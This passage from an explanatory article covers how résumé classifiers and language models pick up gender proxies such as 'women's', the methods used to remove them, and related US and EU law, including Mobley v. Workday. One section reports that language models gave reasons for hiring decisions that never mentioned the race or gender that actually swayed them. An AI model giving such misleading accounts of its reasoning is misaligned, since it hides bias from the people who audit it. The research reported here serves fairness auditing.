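In the same audit, the researchers found that they could rank their artificial CVs almost perfectly by length, because the language model that wrote them had produced longer documents for stronger candidates. When they generated a new set with similar lengths, the correlation between length and quality fell from 0.86 to 0.40, but the correlation between quality and the number of named publication venues rose from 0.77 to 0.93. They write that "controlling one proxy promotes the next." The result resembles what happened to "dance", though the comparison isn't exact, because these were proxies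 for a candidate's quality, not gender, and a different language model wrote the second set.

Women's and men's résumés also differ in length. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, analysed 6.9 million Chinese résumés and found that women tended to write shorter résumés with longer sentences. The overall pattern of meaning, measured with word vectors, also differed. Deleting a list of words cannot remove these differences. An employer could have software rewrite every résumé in the same style, but the German study shows that a language model can add its own signs of gender if it is given the applicant's name.

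Deletion is also a poor way to close a gap that comes from a real qualification. If the firm interviewed everyone with Java experience, women would get interviews at two thirds of the men's rate, and deleting "Java" would equalise the rates only by ignoring a qualification the job requires. The firm could instead reconsider the requirement itself, by asking whether new hires need Java on the first day or could be taught it.

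A firm can find such gaps only by comparing outcomes for women and men, so it needs to know applicants' gender. If it deletes every sign of gender from its records, it cannot check whether the deletion worked. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore say that monitoring must happen outside their tool, which has no access to applicants' identities. The firm can ask applicants for their gender on a separate form, keep the answers from the classifier and the recruiters, and use them only to compare outcomes.

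## Changing the model instead of the text

Deleting "women's" from résumés doesn't remove the bias in a firm's hiring records, so a retrained classifier can learn the same bias from another word, such as "dance". Developers can instead keep the résumés whole and change the training data, the training objective, the model's representation of a résumé, or how the firm uses the scores. Some of these methods rely on a list of words, as deletion does. Others require data on past applicants' gender, which lets them address bias from words that nobody listed.

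### Training data

Adding gender-swapped copies is the method closest to deletion. For every training résumé, the developer adds a copy with the listed words changed and the label kept. A résumé with "women's chess club" gets a copy with "chess club", and a résumé with "chess club" gets a copy with "women's chess club".

In the example with 10,000 applicants, suppose that every résumé mentions some club, so the developer can always add or remove "women's". The copies double the data to 20,000 résumés. Half of them contain the word, and 900 résumés in each half have the label "hired", so the weight of "women's" is zero. But the copies leave "dance" in place, and its weight becomes −0.39, as it did after deletion. The advantage over deletion is that new applicants' résumés stay intact.

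Reweighting gives some training examples more influence on the loss than others. If the examples are weighted so that women make up half of the total weight among the hired applicants and half among the rejected ones, gender no longer has any association with the outcome. The words "women's" and "dance" then both get a weight of zero, and the developer doesn't need a word list. Balancing only the overall numbers of women and men is not enough, since the word "women's" still had a weight of −0.45 with 5,000 of each.

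Reweighting works here because the firm's recruiters reacted to gender rather than to the words. If they had hired 5% of applicants with "women's" on their résumés and 10% of the rest, regardless of gender, reweighting would only have shrunk the word's weight from −0.75 to −0.69.

Results on real text are less encouraging. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) trained the language model BERT to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, without pronouns. They first evened out the numbers of women and men in each occupation by dropping biographies of the more common gender. However closely they balanced the numbers, the differences between women's and men's true positive rates stayed the same, but removing 75 words whose BERT vectors were close to those for "he" and "she" reduced the bias in every occupation.

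Baksi and colleagues think rebalancing failed because it does not change the words around the pronouns. BERT's earlier training on general text may also contribute, but adding random noise to its word vectors made little difference either, so the reason remains unclear.

### The training objective

A developer can also add a penalty to the loss for attributions to listed words, for example λ times the sum of their squares. In a linear model, a word's attribution is proportional to its weight. As λ rises, the weight of "women's" shrinks to zero and the weight of "dance" again moves to −0.39. In a neural model, the result also depends on the attribution method. Penalising attention to gender words, as Pruthi and colleagues did, can hide the model's use of those words without preventing it.

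Adversarial training doesn't need a list. The adversary is a second model that learns to predict gender from the first model's representation of a text. The two train together. If h(x) is the representation of text x, training adjusts the first model to minimise

(classifier's loss on h(x)) − λ × (adversary's loss on h(x))

while it adjusts the adversary to minimise the adversary's own loss. The first model is therefore better off when its representation helps to predict the label but not gender, and λ sets how much the second aim counts.

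Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether the information was gone. They trained a neural network on 160,000 tweets to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user. The data contained equal numbers of tweets by women and men for each label, so a random guess at the writer's gender would be right half the time. When the network was trained without an adversary, a new classifier could predict gender from its representations with 60.1% accuracy.

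An adversary can fail to predict gender even when the representations still encode it. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. The researchers then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations, and it predicted gender correctly 58.5% of the time. Adversarial training had removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 percentage points above chance, and accuracy on the main task had fallen from 77.5% to 75.6%.

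Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once helped to some extent. The best setting for gender used five adversaries and lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.1%, but no setting was best for every task. In a test where race was strongly associated with the label, as gender is with hiring in biased records, most of the stronger adversaries let through more information about race than the standard one did.

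Rare words may be one reason for the leak. In the race experiment, Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets from which fresh classifiers consistently identified the writer's race had rarer words than other tweets. They suggest that training had updated these words too few times to remove the information. The name of a small women's college would be similarly rare. A résumé would probably leak more than a tweet because it is much longer. However, being able to recover a writer's gender from the network doesn't show that its predictions depended on gender.

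### Training with gender included

The model learned a weight for "women's" because gender was left out of it. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose including the protected attribute, here each past applicant's real gender, in training and then entering the same value, such as the average, for every new applicant.

In the worked example, training gives

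log-odds = −2.20 − 0.75 × female + 0 × "women's"

One applicant in five is a woman, so the developer sets "female" to 0.2 for everyone. The log-odds are then −2.35 and the predicted chance is 8.7%, with or without "women's" on the résumé. "Dance" also gets a weight of zero. If the firm had favoured Java experience among both women and men, "Java" would keep the positive weight that comes from this preference.

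The developer has to enter the same value for everyone, because with applicants' real gender the model would predict 5% for women and 10% for men. That would reproduce the firm's full gap, whereas the classifier without gender reproduced only a seventh of it.

Regularisation can also leave some of the penalty on "women's". With the stronger L2 setting from earlier (λ = 10), the word keeps a weight of about −0.04, because the loss is lower when the word and the gender feature share the penalty.

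The method fails more seriously if the recruiters penalised the word itself. "Women's" then keeps its weight of −0.75 and the female coefficient is zero, so entering the same value for everyone changes nothing. Applicants with "women's" on their résumés still get a 5% prediction and everyone else gets 10%.

| Remedy | "women's", biased against women | "dance", biased against women | "women's", biased against the word |
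|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| Swapped copies, or a strong attribution penalty on "women's" | 0 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Reweighting within each outcome | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Gender included, then the same for everyone | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

(The first two columns of weights are for a classifier that uses both words, and the last is for one that uses only "women's".)

A firm could combine the approaches by including gender in training and removing "women's". The remaining words would then have weights of zero in both versions of the example. The firm would still have to know which words its recruiters disliked.

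For free text, a developer can apply the same idea by scoring a male and a female version of each application and averaging the two scores. Isley, Gaebler and Goel tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's. They turned the documents into vectors with an OpenAI model and trained a ridge regression to predict the biased labels from the vectors.

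With averaging, switching the name, pronouns and other cues the researchers had listed can't change a score. Yet the averaged model selected substantially fewer women, and a weaker class, than the best method in the study. The cause was an advantage for women that the model showed even when trained on the original scores, before the researchers added any bias. It rated the female version of an application 0.64 points higher on average, although the officers' own scores showed no clear gender difference after accounting for qualifications.

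Isley and colleagues suggest that the vectors left out some qualifications that were more common among women, and that signs of gender served as a proxy for them. Averaging removed the credit women got from those signs without restoring the missing qualifications. They point out that a similar gap in the data, and not only biased hiring, could explain Amazon's penalty for "women's".

### Removing gender from the representation

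Isley and colleagues also derived how much of the bias in the labels reaches the model. In their experiment,

bias = bias with the original labels + 2b × R

Here "bias" is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions, and b is the average number of points added to men's scores and taken from women's. R measures how strongly the vectors reveal gender. A model that reads only the vectors assigns a probability to "man", and R is that probability for the male version minus that for the female version.

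R was 0.91, so with b at 2.5, the formula gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or 3.9 points in favour of the male version. Women's share of the top 20% of applicants fell almost to zero. If R were zero, the bias in the labels could not affect this comparison, so lowering R is a reasonable aim.

Projection tries to do this after the model has turned the text into numbers. If v is a gender direction of length 1 and h is a vector, the edited vector is

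h′ = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far h extends along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that component from h. Most of the gender information remains after the subtraction, as Gonen and Goldberg showed for word vectors.

Projection can make a classifier more biased. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found this in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, where they predicted occupations from biographies. The standard method removes the gender direction only from words that ought to be neutral and leaves words such as "she" and "mother" unchanged. These gendered words then become a clearer signal, because the words around them carry less gender information. Removing the direction from every word reduced the bias.

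Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes more than one direction. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction that classifier used, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than chance. This often takes dozens of rounds and can remove useful information.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do it in one step. They proved that no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess if, and only if, women's and men's vectors have the same average. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

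h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − average of h)

W rescales the vectors so that their numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. P picks out the direction in which women's and men's averages now differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two genders, this removes one dimension. In a test with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some information about part of speech.

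LEACE would remove every penalty in the original worked example. The firm's decisions depended on gender but not on "women's" or "dance", so once the average word features of women and men match, those of hired and rejected applicants match too, and a linear classifier gains nothing by weighting either word. If the recruiters had penalised "women's" itself, a classifier could still penalise that word and offset the penalty with a bonus for "dance", because women's and men's average scores would stay equal.

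Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the *Bias in Bios* biographies, using vectors from BERT:

| Vectors and classifier | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 19.8 points |
| Edited vectors, existing classifier | 77.3% | 8.4 points |
| Edited vectors, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 15.8 points |

Retraining the occupation classifier on the edited vectors restored about two thirds of the gap that the edit had removed, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors on the data used to fit LEACE.

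*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that helps to explain this. Suppose a score averages 1 for hired applicants and 0 for rejected ones, whatever their gender. If a firm hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, men average 0.10 and women 0.05. LEACE makes these averages equal. Afterwards, either the score can no longer separate hired from rejected applicants, or women and men with the same outcome must have different average scores. In the second case, a linear classifier can still detect gender among the hired applicants, the rejected ones or both.

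He and colleagues therefore offer a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately within each outcome. They tested both versions on face photographs and chest X-rays, not on text. The new version keeps whatever association exists between the label and the attribute, which makes sense when the label is a correct diagnosis. But if the label records a biased recruiter's decisions, that association is the bias the firm wants to remove.

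The older approach, which trains a model on vectors whose numbers are all uncorrelated with gender, has the opposite problem. It pushes selection rates for women and men towards equality, even when one group is better qualified. Isley and colleagues also trained a model this way in the admissions experiment. It selected a weaker class than the best method did, and switching an applicant's apparent gender still changed its scores.

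The best method replaced the general-purpose vectors with scores on 396 criteria, which the researchers wrote with help from admissions staff. The criteria covered matters such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Language models scored every application on each criterion, and the final model used only those scores. The scores predicted gender with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.996 for the original vectors and 0.81 for vectors made from text without names, pronouns and similar cues. Switching gender had almost no effect, and the selected classes were the most balanced and had the highest scores at every level of added bias.

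This method is closer to changing the job criteria than to editing the model, and it depends on the criteria being right. When the researchers biased the labels in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class declined because these subjects were among the criteria. A firm whose records give too much weight to "Java" would have the same problem.

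### Editing a language model's internal vectors

Employers who use a ready-made language model often start with an instruction not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) wrote four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. They tested them on 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changing only the names and pronouns. With a simple prompt, the instructions kept differences in interview rates between groups close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

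The researchers then made the prompts more realistic but kept the same instructions. They added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from a public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

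The racial gaps depended on the exact combination of details in the prompt. With information about Meta included, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons first, but returned when the prompt also included a requirement to select only the top 10%. Removing a passage in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference.

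The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black candidates and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white candidates and male candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed the model's decision, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

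*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten pairs of models, each before and after the training that adapts a model to people's preferences, and finds that this training made the hiring advantage for women about five times as large. Across all the models with this training, women were 13% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. The earlier versions were not better screeners, however, because they hardly responded to qualifications either.

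Because instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the vectors inside four openly available models. They did this in four steps:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in the person's gender, and average its vectors for women and for men at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the gender direction u.
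3. Calculate how far each group's average extends along u, and take the midpoint m.
4. When the model processes a résumé, replace every vector h with h − (h·u − m)u, at every token and in every layer.

They did the same for race. The edit moves every vector to the midpoint along u, so it works whichever group the model favours. Ordinary projection moves vectors to zero along u instead, which badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that subtracting such a direction gives the same result as LEACE when the vectors average zero and their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

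The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. The directions worked on the real résumés even though the invented scenarios had little in common with them. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also changed how many people got interviews. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after, while Mistral's rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but a rise of 13.5 points seems too large for that alone. An employer would need to check that the edited model still chooses the right candidates.

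The edit also reduced bias when only a college affiliation hinted at the candidate's race. This is the closest test to a proxy word for gender, but it didn't cover gender and included no women's college. A gender direction learned from names might miss "women's chess club" or "empathetic", especially since *It's How You Ask* found information about names and about gendered wording in largely separate directions. Employers also can't use this method on a commercial model that gives no access to its internal vectors.

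A model that selects men and women for interview at equal rates may still distinguish between them internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction in models' vectors associated with expertise and shows that moving the vectors along it changes the models' decisions on IT applicants. The researchers conclude that tests of decisions often understate the differences that models represent internally. A small internal difference could start to affect decisions when an employer changes the prompt.

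### Equal groups, unequal treatment of individuals

A firm can also intervene after the model has scored the applicants, by setting separate cut-offs for women and men so that the same share of qualified people in each group passes. This closes the gap between the groups but doesn't change how applicants rank within either one.

Maria Keller had a 38% predicted chance of an interview, and the cut-off was 50%. If the model had treated "women's" and "Larkmoor" as neutral, her predicted chance would have been 69%. Suppose the firm lowers the cut-off for women to 45% and this equalises the groups. Keller is still rejected, while a woman with the same qualifications but neither word on her résumé gets an interview, as she would have before.

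Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, measured this problem on the *Bias in Bios* biographies. They trained one model to score how closely a biography resembled those of women, after removing pronouns and balancing the genders within each occupation. Within each occupation, they then checked whether women with more feminine-coded biographies got higher or lower scores from the occupation classifier than other women did. They calculated how closely this pattern followed women's share of the occupation. A result of 0 means no relationship, and a result near 1 means that the more men dominate an occupation, the more the classifier favours women whose biographies resemble men's.

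| Text representation and remedy | Gap between women and men | Link with gendered writing | Same link, without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, reweighting | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Word vectors, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word vectors, separate classifiers for women and men | 0.060 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Word vectors, adversary | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, reweighting | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
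| BERT, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| BERT, separate classifiers for women and men | 0.22 | 0.48 | −0.05 |

Separate cut-offs closed the group gap completely, but with word vectors they left the strongest link with gendered writing. The adversary, which in this study tried to predict gender from the classifier's predictions, left the weakest link for word vectors but also the largest gap. A firm that chose a remedy by the group gap alone would therefore pick separate cut-offs, which did the least for women like Keller.

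Some gendered words are relevant to an occupation, as "computer" is for a software engineer, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with a gender score that ignored words characteristic of the occupation among both women and men (last column). The link remained clear for word vectors with separate cut-offs but almost disappeared for BERT, so much of what BERT seemed to reward may have been relevant to the job. The measure describes a pattern across occupations and doesn't show how much any one woman loses.

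A firm that has equalised its results for women and men can check for this problem by comparing equally qualified women. If those whose résumés mention a women's club or college get lower scores, the model is still penalising the mention.

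## How discrimination law treats proxy words

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against sex discrimination at work, covers disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact can occur without intent, when a practice that looks neutral, such as a minimum height requirement, puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. If a classifier has learned from old hiring decisions to penalise "women's", the penalty is usually easier to challenge as disparate impact, because the employer may not have known about it.

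### Disparate treatment

*Mobley v. Workday*, a California lawsuit over hiring software, has produced the most detailed US rulings on automated screening so far. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed what an applicant must show for disparate treatment. The applicant must belong to a protected group, have been qualified for the job and have suffered an adverse decision. In addition, either the employer must have treated similar people outside the group better, or other circumstances must suggest discrimination.

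Maria Keller, the invented applicant whose résumé mentions a women's chess club, could point to a man who had the same qualifications, listed an ordinary chess club and got an interview. The firm would reply that nobody meant the classifier to disadvantage women. Even if the firm knew about the penalty, that might not prove intent. Lin cited appeals court rulings that an employer's awareness of a policy's adverse effects is not enough. If an engineer found the weight of −0.8 and left it in place, Keller would have useful evidence, but she would still have to show why the firm kept it.

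Lin also cited *Hazen Paper v. Biggins*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about a 62-year-old man whose employer fired him shortly before he qualified for a pension. The pension depended on years of service, which correlate with age. The Court held that acting on years of service is not in itself age discrimination, but left open whether an employer discriminates by age if it targets people near a pension because it assumes they are old. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who rejects the captain of a women's chess club discriminates by sex if the reason is that the entry reveals a woman, but not if the reason is a dislike of all chess clubs. A classifier has no motives, so a court would have to consider the motives of the people who built it or chose to use it.

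Some repairs carry their own legal risk. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of sex. If a court counted a résumé score as a test, separate cut-offs for women and men would be unlawful even if the firm meant them to correct a bias. The rule covers how a firm treats applicants' scores, so it doesn't directly address the use of gender data in training.

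### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

For disparate impact, Lin's order requires a plaintiff to show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice or criterion responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. Counterfactual tests are useful for showing causation. If an auditor rescores every résumé with "women's" neutralised and the gap between women and men shrinks, the word caused that part of the gap.

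US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to judge whether a disparity is large enough to matter. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

A screening tool can pass this test and still penalise "women's" severely. In the earlier example of 8,000 men and 2,000 women, the word appears on 40 of the men's résumés and 400 of the women's. Suppose a tool selects for interview 20% of the applicants whose résumés lack the word.

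| Applicants with "women's" | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% interviewed, so no penalty | 1,600 (20.0%) | 400 (20.0%) | 1.00 |
| 10% interviewed | 1,596 (19.95%) | 360 (18.0%) | 0.90 |
| All rejected | 1,592 (19.9%) | 320 (16.0%) | 0.804 |

A tool that rejects every applicant with "women's" on the résumé would pass the four-fifths rule, because four in five women don't use the word. Interviewing everyone with Java experience would fail it, because the share of women with that experience in the earlier example was only two thirds of the share of men.

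The four-fifths rule is only a guideline, and the agencies also recognise smaller differences as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. If the tool rejected everyone with the word, the gap would be 3.9 points, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. With the milder penalty, chance would produce a gap as large as the tool's about once in 20 times, and a smaller firm with the same penalty would have no statistically significant gap.

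An employer can't necessarily defend a selection step that disadvantages one group by pointing to balanced final results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees passed a written test for promotion at 68% of the White employees' rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that the final results were no defense for the test, because Title VII protects individuals. A résumé tool that offset its penalty for "women's" with a bonus for "netball" would be open to the same objection.

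The law is less clear on whether one word in a model counts as a separate practice. Title VII requires plaintiffs to show the effect of each practice they challenge, unless the parts of the decision process can't be separated for analysis. The weight of "women's" is easy to separate in a linear model. In a neural model, the word's effect depends on the rest of the résumé, so a plaintiff might have to challenge the whole tool and would then need to show a gap in its overall results. The women in the table's middle row could have trouble showing that gap.

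### Job-relatedness

Once a plaintiff has shown disparate impact, the employer can defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The business necessity defence does not apply to intentional discrimination.

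A firm could defend counting Java experience for a job that involves writing Java from the first day. If new hires spend their first two months learning the firm's own software anyway, a plaintiff could propose a general programming test instead.

The penalty for "women's" is much harder to defend. To show that the word relates to the job, the firm would need evidence about how well people perform once hired, because accurately predicting its recruiters' past choices is not enough. Few firms have hired enough members of women's chess clubs to measure their performance.

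### Credentials that signal both gender and skill

The hard case is a credential that reveals both gender and something about ability. Suppose Larkmoor, Keller's women's college, has an excellent computer science department. The firm could ignore the college's name, give it whatever weight the firm's data supports, or value the degree the same as one from a comparable mixed college. Title VII doesn't prescribe any of these.

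Ignoring the credential is the easiest policy to apply and check. It requires no performance data and removes a penalty that the firm can't explain. But it puts women at a new disadvantage if Keller loses her credit for being captain while the captain of an ordinary chess club keeps it. Ignoring all clubs and colleges would avoid this, but it would also discard useful information about everyone.

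A firm has the strongest case for keeping the learned weight on a college's name when it has measured job performance. If graduates of Larkmoor, a women's college, are better programmers than their other qualifications suggest, ignoring the name makes hiring less accurate and hurts those graduates. However, ten Larkmoor applicants are too few for a reliable estimate, and biased managers can distort performance ratings. Raising scores for the name can also cause legal trouble, because Title VII protects men too, and they can't earn a Larkmoor degree.

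Treating a women's credential as equal in value to its counterpart works well for most clubs and offices. Running a women's chess club takes the same organising as running any other, so "captain" should earn the same credit in both. Finding a fair counterpart can be difficult, as it is when choosing comparison text for a counterfactual test, and sometimes the credentials differ. The International Chess Federation requires a rating of 2,300 for the title of woman grandmaster and 2,500 for grandmaster, which women can also earn. A school hiring a chess coach could reasonably distinguish between the two titles, but a firm hiring a programmer would have little reason to.

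For clubs, equal value is a sensible default, and an employer should need job-related evidence to depart from it. For colleges, it is usually better to measure the skill directly, through coursework or a programming test. This credits a Larkmoor graduate for what she learned and is the kind of less harmful alternative a plaintiff could propose in court.

### State and city rules on proxies

California's rules on automated hiring tools address proxies most directly. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". The Act is the state's employment discrimination law. The rules list "screening resumes for particular terms or patterns" among the tasks of an automated-decision system. They prohibit selection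 criteria, including proxies, that discriminate on a protected basis, subject to any available defence. They took effect on October 1, 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI*.

This definition requires only correlation, whereas a proxy word as described so far must also change the model's output. The difference matters little in practice, because California prohibits only proxies that discriminate. The word "closely" is a bigger problem, because the definition sets no threshold. In the worked example, women wrote 91% of the résumés with "women's", but the correlation between the word and gender is only 0.38 because most women don't use it. A word like "helped" would probably not qualify, and neither would any single one of the five weak words that together make an applicant likely to be a woman, although a court could treat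 the combination as a category of its own.

In California, a court can also consider as evidence whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. Employers must keep the data from these systems for at least four years, so a rejected applicant's lawyers may be able to rerun the comparison later. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) mentions, among the harms that prompted the rules, a tool that rejects women by imitating a company's mostly male workforce. The ACLU describes Amazon's tool in much the same way.

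Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, but names no other proxy. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring, and prohibits any such use that has a discriminatory effect. A penalty for "women's" would fall under that prohibition, so an applicant would have to show that the penalty had a discriminatory effect, not just that the model penalised the word.

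New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not regulate a tool's criteria, require tests of individual words, or set a ratio that a tool must reach. An employer could lawfully publish the 0.804 from the table without anyone learning that the tool rejects every résumé with "women's".

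Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there can't escape liability by arguing that nobody chose the model's penalty.

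### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. According to its preamble, these systems may continue historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women. Providers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't list forbidden words or define a proxy, but a provider that examined its data properly would have to ask why résumés with "women's" had worse outcomes. An audit of selection rates alone can miss this.

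The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date now applies. EU equality law already prohibits direct and indirect sex discrimination in hiring, whichever date applies.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every application had failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

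Much of Mobley's case concerns proxies. His résumé lists his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year, 1995. He alleges in his complaint that screening tools can infer protected traits from inputs such as "zip code, college attended, and membership in certain groups". Maria Keller's résumé also reveals her gender through colleges and groups. In the 2024 order, Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could infer from this information that Mobley was Black and over 40. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. To support causation, she noted that the complaint cited Amazon's abandoned tool as an example of a neutral algorithm with a disparate impact on women.

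Lin also ruled that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent if its tools reject applicants or recommend whom to advance. At the hearing she had described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable. The same argument would apply to a tool that secretly screened out graduates of women's colleges. Lin distinguished tools that take part in hiring decisions from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birthdate. Her order doesn't settle whether a general-purpose chatbot takes part in the decision when an employer asks it to rate résumés.

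The case now includes sex discrimination claims, although descriptions of it often mention only race, age and disability. In November 2025 Mobley asked to add these claims and three plaintiffs, and the court found good cause for the late change, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The plaintiffs have not publicly identified "women's" or any similar word as the cause of the alleged discrimination.

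The proxy argument has since spread to disability. In March 2026 Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim that the software had discriminated against her because of cancer and asthma. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that a screening tool could detect either condition, but expected many more claims about inferred traits. The plaintiff then added that the tools could pick up medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and on June 22, 2026 Lin let this version proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example of such "proxy indicators". As Maatman and colleagues explain, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the new theory went beyond the changes the court had allowed, but she did not decide whether the software penalises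 gaps.

In the same ruling, Lin allowed claims under California law by people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact.

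Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. The first statement doesn't address proxies such as Morehouse. Test results might, but the plaintiffs can't see them because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The privilege applies because the company's lawyers had curated the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. In California, good testing can support an employer's defence, but the employer may have to reveal the tests to rely on them.

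The next dispute is over who can sue together. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a collective action on age, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action on September 14, 2026. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request in November and asked her to break up the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

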